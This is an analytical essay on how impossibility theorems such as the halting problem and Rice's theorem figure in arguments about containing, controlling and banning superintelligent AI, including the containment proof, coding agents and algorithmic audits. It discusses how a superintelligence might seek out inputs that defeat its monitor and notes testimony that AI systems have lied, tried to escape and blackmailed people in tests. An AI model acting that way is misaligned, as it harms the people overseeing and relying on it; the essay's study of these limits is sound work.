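# How formal impossibility theorems are used and misused in arguments about AI governance

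## What an impossibility theorem proves, and how it becomes a policy argument

An impossibility theorem is a proof that no object of a stated kind can meet every condition on a stated list. The best-known ones come from logic, computer science, statistics and the theory of voting. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no single program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. This question is called the halting problem, and it is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer it correctly in every case. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that no rule for turning individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking meets a short list of fairness conditions. Both proofs now appear in arguments about how governments should treat artificial intelligence (AI), although neither mentions it.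 These arguments come as lawmakers in the United States and Britain have proposed bills to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), as *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports.

People have drawn opposite lessons from the halting problem. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, wants a moratorium on general superintelligence that would become permanent if control turns out to be unsolvable. When the interviewer on the podcast Into the Impossible (*Roman Yampolskiy*, June 2026) suggested that humans can in principle solve any problem, he replied with a survey of more than fifty impossibility results and named the halting problem first. *Would Super AI Cure Cancer — or Destroy the Earth?* (2021), an article on the news site Mind Matters, reports a proof, built on the halting problem, that no program could reliably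 contain a superintelligent AI. But the article then gives reasons "for thinking none of this will ever be a concern", chiefly that much of human thought is not computable and so lies beyond any machine.

Turing's proof contains neither conclusion. Yampolskiy acknowledged in the same interview that designers could bypass the halting problem by sticking to programs that do halt, and that no single result on his list is crucial to his argument.

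### The parts of a theorem

If two diagonally opposite corner squares are removed from a chessboard, thirty-one dominoes cannot cover the rest, even though sixty-two squares remain and each domino covers two. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves thirty-two squares of one colour and thirty of the other. A domino always covers one square of each colour, so thirty-one dominoes would need thirty-one squares of each.

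This small theorem has all the parts of the large ones. The class of objects is the set of ways to lay dominoes on this board. The conditions are that the dominoes cover every square, do not overlap and do not stick out over the edge. The quantifier is "no", because no arrangement works, including those nobody has tried and those a much cleverer tiler might think of. That reach makes such theorems attractive to people who argue about superintelligence. The theorem also depends on an idealisation that is easy to overlook, namely that nobody cuts a domino.

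The result may no longer apply if any of these conditions is relaxed. Thirty dominoes laid along the rows cover sixty of the sixty-two squares and leave only the two remaining corners bare. If the tiler saws the thirty-first domino in half, the halves fill those corners. The proof is still correct, but it no longer applies to what the tiler is doing. Mario Brcic, in *Impossibility theorems in AI*, quotes a similar warning from the computer scientist Richard Lipton. Lipton argues that someone who proves that no method of a certain kind solves a problem should look harder at methods outside that kind, and he complains that people who write such proofs are often careless about whether the kind includes every possible approach.

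Quantifiers cause the most trouble. Suppose somebody claims to have a method for tiling any chessboard with dominoes after two squares are removed. The claim is false, because a board missing two opposite corners can't be tiled. But a tiling exists whenever the missing squares differ in colour. A closed loop can pass once through all sixty-four squares, and the two gaps cut it into stretches of even length, which dominoes fill exactly. Of the 2,016 ways to remove two squares, 1,024 leave a board that dominoes can cover. So no method works for every board, even though slightly more than half of the boards can be tiled. Worst-case results are of this type. They show that every method fails on some instance, but not how common such instances are.

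The order of the quantifiers also matters. No one can tile the board with its opposite corners removed. In Turing's theorem, every proposed checker fails on some program, but a different checker may get that program right.

### From proof to policy

A policy argument built on an impossibility theorem combines the theorem with two premises. The linking premise is that a real system and a real legal requirement meet the theorem's conditions. The value premise is about what ought to follow, for instance that nobody may deploy a machine whose safety they cannot guarantee. The proof establishes neither premise, so a reader can accept the theorem and still reject either one. The linking premise is a question of engineering and law, and the value premise is a question of how much risk people should bear.

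In *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, Tam Hunt, a public policy lawyer and philosopher, and Yampolskiy (2023) go through all three steps in a few paragraphs. They first claim that the problem of controlling superintelligence demonstrably has no solution. They connect this to actual machines by arguing that control would require people to explain and predict an AI's choices and to verify those explanations and predictions, which nobody can do reliably for a system cleverer than its overseers. That leaves only probabilistic confidence, the kind people have in software and long mathematical proofs. They write that with stakes this high it is "not acceptable to have only probabilistic confidence", and conclude that AI development should pause.

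The essay's argument depends mostly on that last step. Without it, AI is in the same position as bridges and aircraft, whose builders also work with probabilities. Hunt defends the step in a later Scientific American opinion piece, *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, arguing that a superintelligence would exploit any hole in its safeguards, however small. He also reports a reply from Jan Leike, then a head of safety research at OpenAI, that the real world offers nothing perfect, only "good enough" and "not good enough". Even Hunt and Yampolskiy disagree about the odds. Yampolskiy guessed that safety research might raise the chance of a controllable AI from 1 percent to 2 percent, while Hunt thought one in a trillion to two in a trillion more likely. Their starting figures differ by a factor of ten billion, and no theorem that either man cites could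 establish which is closer to the truth.

Other writers start from the same mathematics and arrive at a different policy. *The Verification Gap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, invokes Rice's theorem (every non-trivial property of what programs compute is undecidable over all programs) and Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. It recommends "adaptive risk management", which consists of layered defences, formal verification of the subsystems that allow it, and explicit budgets for the remaining risk. Sawsan Haider, a Cambridge scholar, also argues from Gödel and the halting problem that complete control is unattainable, and recommends managing the risk. Both accept most of the linking premise in the argument for a ban, but differ from it on what to do when certainty is unavailable.

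Yampolskiy's argument for his value premise is the best part of his case. On Into the Impossible, he asks listeners to imagine a system that makes billions of decisions a minute, where a single bad one kills everyone. A failure rate of one in a billion would then bring disaster almost at once. The arithmetic is sound. At a billion independent decisions a minute, that rate gives about a 63 percent chance of at least one failure in the first minute, and keeping the yearly chance below 1 percent would take a failure rate of roughly two in every hundred quadrillion decisions. But this is an estimate of error rates and their consequences that does not depend on the halting problem, and the result would be very different if most errors are harmless or if people can catch them in time.

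### Five questions to ask of any such argument

The same five questions apply whether a theorem serves a case for regulation or a case against it.

A theorem that rules out a method for all cases may not rule out success in a particular case. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) uses Rice's theorem to show that no procedure can decide, for an arbitrary AI model, whether its outputs meet a non-trivial standard of alignment. It adds that there is an enumerable set of provably aligned AIs (a program could list them one after another), built from a finite set of operations that each have a proof. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, a reply to the containment proof from CSER, a Cambridge research centre, disputes the linking premise on similar grounds: people can predict particular programs, and designers could build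 an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. Whether anyone can build a competitive system that way is a separate and harder question, because today's large models are trained, not assembled from proven parts. Retellings easily lose the distinction between a general method and a particular case. The Max Planck Society's press release on the containment proof, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, announced that control would be "fundamentally impossible".

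An impossibility theorem may rule out only perfect success, or it may rule out approximate success too. In The Great Simplification (2026), a podcast interview, Yampolskiy compares controlling superintelligence to perpetual motion. He describes a "perpetual safety machine" that must never make a mistake, however much it improves itself and whoever attacks it. That standard is impossible to meet, and a power station couldn't meet it either. The argument therefore also has to show that anything less than perfect safety is not enough.

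A third question is whether the result concerns the worst case or the typical one. Rare bad cases matter little when chance picks the case, but an opponent can seek them out, which is why Hunt's remark about tiny holes deserves a serious answer. If a superintelligence would search for the one input that defeats its monitor, a worst-case result is the relevant kind, and evidence that the monitor usually works is less reassuring than it seems.

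The policy argument also depends on whether the law demands what the theorem rules out. Rice's theorem rules out a single automatic test that correctly decides, for every possible program, whether that program is harmless, so a statute requiring such a test could not be satisfied. A statute that required reasonable precautions and allowed an acceptable residual risk, meaning the risk that remains after safeguards, would not conflict with the theorem. Yampolskiy and Hunt invoke the precautionary principle, which they say calls for positive proof of safety before deployment. The force of their argument depends largely on whether "proof" means mathematical proof or proof as a court understands it.

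Finally, does the result apply equally to humans, or to technology that people already accept? Yampolskiy grants that it does. He says on The Great Simplification that nobody has ever created a safe human, and that employees steal data and spouses cheat. He replies that humans are roughly equal in power, so many can restrain one, and that a machine a million times smarter would end this balance. That may be right, but his argument then depends on the power gap, which is a forecast about technology, rather than on the impossibility result.

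Arguments that dismiss AI risk have the same flaw. *Межа суперінтелекту* ("The Limit of Superintelligence", 2026), a Ukrainian news article from InternetUA, presents the halting problem as a refutation of the "technological singularity" because computers will never be able to solve some problems. Nobody has shown that humans can solve those problems either, and a machine could be dangerous without solving all of them.

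### A catalogue of limits

Yampolskiy's case relies on the number of impossibility results. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) collects more than forty of them from mathematics, physics, economics and AI research and sorts them by the mechanism that makes the task impossible. On this account, most of the results concern something limited, such as a finite set of rules or a finite body of data, that has to capture something larger.

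| Mechanism | Where the impossibility comes from | Examples in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Finite rules cannot prove every truth or compute every answer | Gödel's incompleteness theorems, the halting problem, Rice's theorem |
| Indistinguishability | Different hidden causes produce the same observations | Working out an agent's preferences from its behaviour alone |
| Induction | A finite body of experience fits many rival models | The no-free-lunch theorems: averaged uniformly over all possible problems, all learning or search methods perform equally |
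| Tradeoffs | Goals conflict, so no option is best on all of them | Arrow's theorem, incompatible criteria of fairness |
| Intractability | An answer exists, but time, memory or human attention runs out | Learning tasks without an efficient method, proofs too long for a person to survey |

Distinguishing between kinds of impossibility is useful because the remedies differ. Faster computers help somewhat with an intractable problem but not with an undecidable one. More data can rule out some rival models, but it cannot distinguish between causes that would produce identical data.

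Brcic and Yampolskiy offer the theorems as "guidelines, reminders, and warnings" for researchers in AI safety, policy and governance, and they call the study of limits the most prudent approach to long-term safety. Their findings are more modest. They conclude that the deductive results rule out 100 percent guarantees but that probabilistic guarantees remain attainable, so they ask how much is enough. They also report that some theorems are too specific or have "implicit assumptions that limit application".

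The survey's main table shows how well established each result is. The classic results of Gödel, Turing, Rice and Arrow are all marked as proven, and so is the containment result. Eight entries are marked as unproved, including the claim that no explanation of certain AI decisions can be both fully accurate and comprehensible. Five more are marked as having proofs that are not rigorous. Three of these are new theorems that the survey introduces with proof sketches. The other two, the unpredictability of superhuman AI and the uncontrollability of AI, are the results that the argument for a ban most depends on.

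According to Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey, the unpredictability proof depends on an unstated definition of superhuman intelligence and leaves room for imperfect predictions that are precise enough to be useful. The uncontrollability proof works only in "degenerate conditions", with self-referring instructions such as "disobey this order". It rules out perfect explicit control, in which the machine takes every instruction literally. Brcic and Yampolskiy observe that the same proof applies to any sufficiently complex agent, including humans, and even to a person's control over himself. They leave open whether gentler forms of control are possible, in which the machine applies common sense, infers what people intend, or judges for itself what is best for them in the long run.

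Yampolskiy's later remark that he could lose any one of fifty results without harm to his argument is therefore weaker than it sounds. A long list of results strengthens an argument if they are independent, but many of the deductive results on his list rely on the same linking premise, that safety means certainty. Anyone who rejects that premise can set all of those results aside at once.

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, Dongxin Guo (2026) argues that a theorem meant to guide practice should come with a boundary that can be computed in advance, a numerical estimate of the consequences of crossing it, and a rule for what to do beyond it. Her main example is a limit on how many steps a language model can reason through unaided, which she puts between nineteen and thirty-one for twelve open models of earlier generations. Past that limit, she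 recommends that designers hand the work to an external tool. Turing's theorem provides no such boundary, since it does not identify which programs resist analysis, let alone quantify the consequences of running one.

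## Undecidability and the claim that superintelligence cannot be contained

Most claims that nobody can contain, verify or control an advanced AI go back to Turing's result on the halting problem. The proof is only a few lines long, and its construction reappears almost unchanged in later arguments about AI.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Suppose a checker called Halts takes the text of any program and any input, and always correctly outputs "stops" or "runs forever" within a finite time. Programs often read other programs as data, as compilers do.

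A programmer could then use Halts as a component of another program, Contrary. Contrary reads the text of a program and runs Halts to check whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. If Halts returns "stops", Contrary loops forever, and if Halts returns "runs forever", Contrary stops at once. When Contrary is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what Halts predicts. This contradicts the supposition that Halts is always right, so no such checker exists.

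Turing's argument does not depend on how Halts works, so greater intelligence cannot get around the result. Computer scientists sometimes imagine an oracle, a device that answers every ordinary halting question correctly. As *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) explains, even a machine with such an oracle cannot solve the halting problem for machines that also have one, because the same argument applies to them.

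If a program stops, anyone can confirm it by running the program and waiting. There is no general method for confirming that a program never stops, although people can often do it for a particular program. For example, a short program could search for a counterexample to Fermat's last theorem and stop if it finds one. For more than 350 years, nobody could have said whether that search would end. Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem, completed in 1994, established that it never will.

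In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended the undecidability result from whether programs stop to almost everything else they do. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) gives the exact statement, which concerns properties of the function a program computes, meaning the relation between its inputs and outputs. A property is trivial if all such functions have it or none do. Rice proved that only the trivial properties are decidable.

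The usual proof, which *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces, turns a test for any such property into a halting checker. For example, someone with a perfect test for whether a program doubles every number could use it to find out whether program X stops on input W. They would write a new program that runs X on W, discards the result, and then doubles the number the user typed in. The new program doubles every number if X stops on W and never answers if X runs forever, so testing it for doubling would reveal whether X stops. The same method works for every other non-trivial property, with a small adjustment when a program that never answers has the property.

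The theorem covers what programs compute, not how they compute it. We can count the states of a Turing machine, which is Fox's example, or check whether a program finishes within a million steps by running it for that many steps. Some questions about how a program runs, such as whether it ever reaches a particular line of its code, are also undecidable, but this must be proved separately. Fox also stresses that the theorem leaves open whether someone can establish a property for a particular program.

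### The containment proof step by step

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to AI safety. Only one of the argument's six elements is a theorem that holds without further assumptions about AI.

| Element | Content | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Harm(R, D) | Returns "true" if program R, run on input D, harms humans, and "false" otherwise | Definition |
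| Control(R, D) | Blocks R if Harm returns "true" and lets it run otherwise | Definition |
| HaltHarm(T, I) | Runs program T on input I, then runs HarmHumans(), a command that harms people | Construction |
| Theorem 1 | No program computes Harm correctly for every R and D | Proved |
| Assumption 2 | A superintelligence can simulate any program on any input, and its language includes HarmHumans() | Assumed |
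| Corollary 3 | No program solves the containment problem | Depends on Assumption 2 |

The proof of Theorem 1 works like the proof about doubling. HaltHarm reaches the harmful command only if T stops on input I. Given HaltHarm with T and I as its input, Harm would therefore return "true" exactly when T stops, which would solve the halting problem. The proof assumes only that running T does no harm in itself, which Alfonseca and colleagues ensure by treating T as cut off from the outside world. The step is correct but has little to do with harm. If HarmHumans() were replaced with a command that prints a smiley face, the same reasoning would prove that no program can predict, for all programs, which of them will print one.

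Containment is defined more strictly here than in everyday use. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm "and allows it otherwise". A gatekeeper that blocked everything would fail this definition, although nothing harmful would get past it. So would a gatekeeper that let through only what it could prove harmless and blocked some harmless programs by mistake. Theorem 1 rules out a gatekeeper that never lets a harmful program through and never blocks a harmless one. Safety requires only that no harmful program gets through, but blocking harmless programs sacrifices usefulness. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge this loss when they observe that sealing an AI off completely would mean forgoing its benefits.

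Harm must also return its answer before the program runs, but preventing harm does not always require predicting it. In HaltHarm, the only dangerous step is one labelled command, and blocking that command would keep everyone safe whether or not T stops. Real harmful actions have no such label, and the same order for chemicals can be innocent or murderous depending on who places it and why. Recognising harm when it is about to happen may well be the most difficult part of containing a real AI. The proof does not address this problem, because its command is harmful by definition.

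Theorem 1 is about programs in general, so Alfonseca and colleagues need Assumption 2 to apply it to superintelligence. They define a superintelligent machine as a programmable machine that receives input from the world, acts on the world according to its output, and can simulate a universal Turing machine (one that can run any program). The definition does not mention intelligence, and a laptop with an internet connection satisfies it under the usual idealisation of unlimited memory. Alfonseca and colleagues also quote Turing's remark that a man with paper, pencil and rubber, under strict discipline, "is in effect a universal machine".

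The ability to simulate any program is also not quite enough for Corollary 3. A computer that runs whatever code people type into it, but can only display the result on a screen, can simulate every Turing machine. Yet it has no means of carrying out HarmHumans(), so we can know that it never will without solving the halting problem. The corollary holds for a machine that carries out any program it finds in its input, including harmful commands. Even if that machine is fixed and fully known, no procedure can tell in every case which inputs lead to harm. But such a machine is a perfectly obedient interpreter, whereas the superintelligence that people fear has its own aims and chooses which programs to run.

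Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers to illustrate how difficult containment would be in practice. A busy beaver is the Turing machine that writes the most symbols on a blank tape before stopping, among all machines with the same number of states. The five-state champion writes 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, and when they were writing, nobody had settled whether about forty other five-state machines ever stop. They argue that if such tiny machines are this hard to analyze, a superintelligence with far more states must be even harder to inspect. Three years later, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the remaining five-state cases with a computer-checked proof and confirmed the champion. The general problem remains undecidable. As Alfonseca and colleagues themselves correctly explain, undecidability does not stop anyone from solving the problem for a given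 size, but the methods have to grow more complex without limit as the size increases.

A program's size is an unreliable guide to how hard its behavior is to predict. Busy beavers are small programs that are interesting because they are hard to predict, whereas engineers usually try to build large programs that other engineers can follow. Large neural networks were neither selected for being unpredictable nor designed to have readable inner workings.

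Alfonseca and colleagues also conclude that people may not even know when a superintelligent machine has arrived. Their argument uses Rice's theorem, which they state too broadly, as covering any non-trivial property "of a Turing machine". That would make even the number of its states undecidable. Fox objects that intelligence probably depends on speed, and that properties that depend on speed lie outside Rice's theorem. A version of ChatGPT that took a year to answer each question would hardly count as intelligent, even if its answers were the same. As Fox acknowledges, his objection rests on a conjecture about what intelligence is. It doesn't prove that intelligence is decidable, but it does show that Rice's theorem alone cannot prove it undecidable. Fox raises a similar doubt about containment, since a machine might leak secrets through the way it computes rather than through its output.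 This doubt matters less, because the proof of Theorem 1 doesn't use Rice's theorem and instead shows directly that a procedure for deciding harm would also decide halting.

### How the claim grew

The paper's claim narrowed during the more than four years it circulated before publication. In the abstract of *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) wrote that containment is impossible in principle. In the 2021 version, they changed this to "total containment" and explained that the halting theorem does not make every program unpredictable. They also added a paragraph after Corollary 3 on the result's practical meaning, in which they compare containment to other undecidable problems that people handle with approximate methods, such as verifying source code. They conclude that, in the best case, people would have to live with an "arbitrarily small, yet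 positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful.

If the error rate can be as small as anyone likes, as this concession allows, the theorem sets no minimum level of risk, so it is compatible with a law that tolerates one failure in a trillion. The concession doesn't guarantee that such a low rate is achievable, because the approximate methods that Alfonseca and colleagues cite concern the halting problem, and nobody has turned them into a test for dangerous AI with a known error rate.

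The closing discussion in the 2021 version is more cautious than its title. Billions of programs run on connected machines without a formal guarantee of safety, and nobody has proved that launching a smartphone app won't set off a nuclear war. People still use their phones and are right to feel safe. Alfonseca and colleagues say it is not obvious that superintelligence would be safe in the same practical sense, and that "computability theory cannot answer this question".

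Little of this caution reached the public. When the preprint appeared, the news site Motherboard reported that a superintelligent AI would be impossible to contain, though it added that this was "all theory, not a guarantee" about the future. The Max Planck Society's press release for the published version contains no such warning and leaves out the error rate. It calls control "fundamentally impossible" and explains that no single algorithm can determine "whether an AI would produce harm to the world". The corollary concerns an algorithm that must be right about every possible case, but a reader of the press release will naturally take "an AI" to mean any AI at all.

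In the same press release, the co-author Iyad Rahwan says that a containment algorithm might halt its own operations, so that nobody would know whether it was still analysing the threat or had already contained it. He concludes that this makes the algorithm unusable. But operators can set a deadline and refuse to run any program the algorithm has not cleared by then. They would block some harmless programs, but that drawback does not make containment impossible.

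The press release therefore overstates the risk that follows from the theorem, which could have harmed safety work. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) replied to the paper in February 2021, partly because of the press coverage. It reasoned that if complex AI really could not be free of unintended consequences, funders would have to withdraw money from formal verification and AI safety research.

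### Particular programs, arbitrary programs and coding agents

CSER gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then ends. This program is perfectly predictable, even though Rice's theorem rules out a general method for predicting the behavior of all programs. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. CSER also points to real software, including an operating system that researchers have formally verified, and observes that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort.

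This alone does not answer Assumption 2. One particular program can still be universal, and then the undecidable question is what it will do with each possible input. CSER recognises this, so its reply also depends on the claim that designers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. It argues that a capable AI would choose routines likely to finish and help with the task. People, similarly, can work through any program with pencil and paper but don't pick programs at random.

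Many AI systems are now agents: a language model writes code, a computer runs it, and the model uses the results to decide what to do next. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, argue that this brings undecidability into ordinary products, because an agent "naturally inherits the halting problem of the tools it is using". They describe an agent that runs a harmless program on the user's input and, if that program finishes, requests a dangerous one. This is the HaltHarm construction carried out by an agent. For a suitable choice of the harmless program, no algorithm can decide which inputs make the agent unsafe, and no procedure can even list the safe ones.

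Turing's argument can also be adapted to safety ratings. Given any algorithm that labels every agent safe or unsafe, one can construct an agent that looks up its own label and does the opposite, requesting a harmless program if the label is "unsafe" and a dangerous one if it is "safe". The algorithm is wrong about that agent on every input.

Both constructions are valid, but they apply less to the agents that companies sell than the paper's title suggests. The agent that waits for a program to finish before doing harm visibly contains its dangerous request, so an inspector could reject it without settling the undecidable question of whether it ever makes that request. Franco and Gershenson accept that the impossibility lies in the programs and "not necessarily on the agent", and that the question becomes decidable, though still intractable, when memory and running time are limited.

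Agents also act through channels that somebody else controls. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives "This agent stays within its refund limit" as an example of a property that no analysis can settle for arbitrary programs. That is true of predicting what the agent's code will do, but a shop can enforce the limit without analysing the code, by having its payment system refuse larger refunds. This works because a simple rule can check the amount of a refund. It works much less well for persuasion, or for a flaw that an agent slips into software it is writing. Franco and Gershenson's result on filters is more relevant to those cases. A dangerous program has infinitely many versions that behave identically, and no filter can recognise all of them without also blocking something harmless.

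So coding agents weaken CSER's reply as a description of how companies build AI, but companies could still build AI that fits the description. Developers choose whether an agent may run arbitrary code, with which permissions and for how long, and a regulator could constrain those choices.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated and rejected the proposal to restrict what programs can do. They write that formal verification works only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs, such as train-scheduling software, and "cannot be useful to the containment of superintelligence". A superintelligence would use a Turing-complete language (one in which people can write any program), have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. They think this is unavoidable if the machine is to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

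The point about languages is weak. Programmers have written verified operating-system kernels in C, which is Turing-complete, because verifying one program does not require verifying every other program that the language can express. The point about the world is much stronger. Nobody has a precise specification of "does not harm humans" for a system that gives advice on epidemics, and without a specification there is nothing to verify. But this is a judgement about what useful AI requires and how well people can describe their aims. It may be correct, and if so the problem would be serious even if the halting problem were decidable.

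### From uncontrollability to a ban

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues more generally that people will never find a safe design for superintelligence because "no such design is possible". He distinguishes four kinds of control with the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and takes the passenger to the gym because it has decided that exercise would do them good.

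Yampolskiy offers something like a formal proof only against explicit control. It uses the paradoxical order "Disobey!", which also appears in Brcic and Yampolskiy's later survey. His case against delegated control is a philosophical argument about identity and values. He argues that a machine serving an improved future version of humanity would be serving somebody else, and might replace the people alive now. He treats implicit and aligned control as compromises between these two extremes, each trading some safety for some control without guaranteeing either. He offers no separate proof against these compromises, although most safety researchers want something close to them.

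In applying Rice's theorem to AI, Yampolskiy begins by granting the standard objection. He agrees with safety researchers that people can design a particular AI instead of having to test an arbitrary one, but argues that in practice they won't. A leading machine learning conference drew more than 10,000 people, while a safety workshop at the same event might draw 100. From this he estimates about a 1 percent chance that safety-minded researchers will build the first general AI, and only about 9 percent even if they are ten times as productive as their colleagues. That leaves roughly a 91 percent chance of having to deal with an "arbitrary AI", so he concludes that the limits Rice discovered will probably apply.

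The word "arbitrary" has two meanings in this argument. In Rice's theorem it means that one test has to work for every possible program, while in Yampolskiy's estimate it means that the builders gave little thought to safety. Rice's theorem does not rule out analysing a carelessly built AI, because that AI is one particular program, although careless construction may make the analysis hopeless in practice. The estimate is a forecast of how seriously the industry will take safety, and conference attendance is weak evidence for that.

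He also places the burden of proof on those who think control is possible. Nobody has shown that the control problem has a solution, he argues, so people should not build machines that depend on one. This is his best argument for a restrictive policy, and it requires no impossibility theorem, only the absence of demonstrated control and the judgement that those who create an extreme risk should have to justify it. Medicines regulators reason similarly when they require evidence from the manufacturer before a sale, although they accept trials and statistics rather than requiring proofs.

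The 2020 paper recommends a milder policy than its conclusion suggests. Yampolskiy writes that people should consider "limited moratoriums" and "even partial bans on certain types of AI technology". He says there is no such thing as partial safety when existential risks are involved. But he also describes a balance between capability and control at which a system could be very beneficial and carry only limited risk. He ends by calling for more safety research because people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts, though such research would have little point if partial safety were worthless.

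Yampolskiy gave evidence to the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights on 17 December 2025. According to the committee's *Uncorrected oral evidence* (2025), he described AI as a dual-use technology, capable of amazing benefits and tremendous harm. When Baroness Lawrence asked whether big technology companies could regulate themselves, he replied that they cannot control what they are developing. He said that no company had published any account of how it would control superintelligence, whether in a journal, a patent or a careful blog post.

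He cited no theorem, and the halting problem, Rice's theorem and his own proofs did not come up in the session. He told the committee that companies cannot control this technology, and supported this by saying that none of them had published a method for doing so. He added that existing systems had already lied, tried to escape and blackmailed people in tests. These are empirical claims, which members of Parliament can check by asking companies for their plans and evaluators for their results. Unlike theorems, they can also go out of date.

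Yampolskiy asked the committee to recommend a ban on "unrestricted general superintelligence" in the UK and, he hoped, worldwide through international collaboration. Developers could still build narrow systems for specific problems such as protein folding. He said the research could restart if people learned to control superintelligence indefinitely. Someone who relied on a proof that control is impossible would have no reason to plan for restarting it. His evidence to Parliament therefore fits the argument from the burden of proof better than the claim that no safe design exists, which makes it more persuasive. Nobody had raised a formal result, so Mollick, who rated his own concern about superintelligence at four or five out of ten against Yampolskiy's eleven, did not dispute one.

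### A case for a halt without a theorem

During the same session Sir Desmond Swayne, a member of the committee, mentioned that he had just received a copy of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Yampolskiy recommended it. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley research organisation that also wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes in his 2020 paper, Yudkowsky says that "impossible" can refer to a mathematical proof from stated axioms or can mean "I can't see any way to do that." He says he had always used the word in the second sense. He also warns that calling friendly AI theoretically impossible claims something about every possible mind, which a single counterexample would refute.

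MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues along the same lines, predicting human extinction if researchers build superintelligence "with anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods". It first argues that AI progress will not stop at the human level, noting that AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to surpassing every human player in three days, and that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. It then argues that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals, that these are very likely to be the wrong goals, and that building one would therefore be lethally dangerous. It calls extinction "the default outcome" unless governments halt development.

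These steps are forecasts that don't depend on an impossibility theorem, and a critic can challenge each of them with evidence about how AI systems behave. They also don't have to be certain. A reader who thinks the claim about pursuing goals is 80 percent likely to be true, and that any such goals would be 80 percent likely to be wrong, should put the chance of both at 64 percent. That is far from proof, but many people would want governments to act on a much smaller chance of extinction.

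The words "current technical understanding or methods" also tie MIRI's position to the state of research. If scientists learned how to give an AI reliable goals, the reason for the halt would weaken. A case based on the halting problem would not weaken in this way, because no progress in AI safety will make the halting problem decidable. That case would also fail if a critic showed that the theorem does not apply, even if superintelligence were as dangerous as MIRI believes.

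MIRI's proposals for enforcement mostly avoid undecidable questions too. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls for a lasting, global and enforceable moratorium, and suggests that governments monitor and restrict advanced chips, limit the publication of algorithmic improvements and steer key researchers towards safer work. MIRI's Malo Bourgon argued in evidence to a Canadian parliamentary committee (reproduced on openparliament.ca) that countries should build the technical, institutional and legal capability to stop frontier development even before they have the political will to use it. An inspector can count chips and measure a data centre's electricity use without predicting what every possible program would compute. Checking whether the chips are running a permitted program is harder, but the inspector is then examining a particular program on particular machines, and can treat a refusal to show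 it as a violation.

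## What undecidability means for audits and certification

Rice's theorem also comes up outside debates about superintelligence, in the audit of software that approves loans, picks tax returns for inspection or allocates visas. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey et al., 2016), a law review article by computer scientists and legal scholars, uses the theorem against the view of many legal writers that publishing a system's source code would make it accountable. Kroll and colleagues argue that publication is often neither necessary nor sufficient.

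Most of the evidence is practical. Heartbleed, a security flaw that threatened most internet users, came from a common programming error in public code, yet nobody noticed it for two years. Commercial tools designed to find such errors also missed it. Running a program shows what it does only on the inputs tested, and a decision system usually has far more possible inputs than anyone can test. Source code is even less informative for machine learning, because it describes how the system learns, not the rule it has learned.

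Kroll and colleagues use the halting problem and Rice's theorem to explain why better tools will never remove the difficulty entirely. They write that no testing method can establish a property for all possible programs, but that testing can be very useful on restricted classes of programs, especially those designed to be easier to test. The theorem supports no stronger conclusion. Their one slight error is to say that any algorithm for such a property "must get some cases wrong", since it could instead leave some cases unanswered. An auditor who is allowed to answer "not shown to be safe" never has to approve a bad program, and much of practical certification depends on being able to give that answer.

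"Accountable Algorithms" concludes that designers should build systems so that others can check them. Its main example is the lottery through which the US State Department awards diversity visas. A losing applicant who reads the source code still can't tell whether officials used that code, or whether they ran it many times and kept the result they liked. Officials could instead publish a cryptographic commitment before the draw, which works like a sealed envelope whose contents nobody can change. A zero-knowledge proof, which establishes a statement without revealing the private data behind it, could then show that the announced rules produced each result. This avoids the halting problem because the auditor checks only what the program did, not everything it might do.

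Desai, in *Algorithms and The Law*, a presentation that builds on this work, first states the limit too strongly. He says that even with a precise specification and complete access, it is impossible to test whether a system will produce a certain outcome, or whether it already has. He infers that testing an algorithm to show it does not discriminate is unworkable. But a bank's lending model is one particular program. An auditor can run it on a hundred thousand past applications, compare the results for men and women, and check a reliable log to see what the model decided last year. Undecidability does not prevent such an audit, though the audit cannot cover every future applicant.

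Desai then corrects the impression under the heading "Not a Free Pass". A general testing tool may not exist, but companies can build programs that are open to analysis, and computer scientists can sometimes guarantee that such a program has a stated property. He leaves open how to handle systems not designed for evaluation, such as existing search engines and spam filters, and systems that keep changing.

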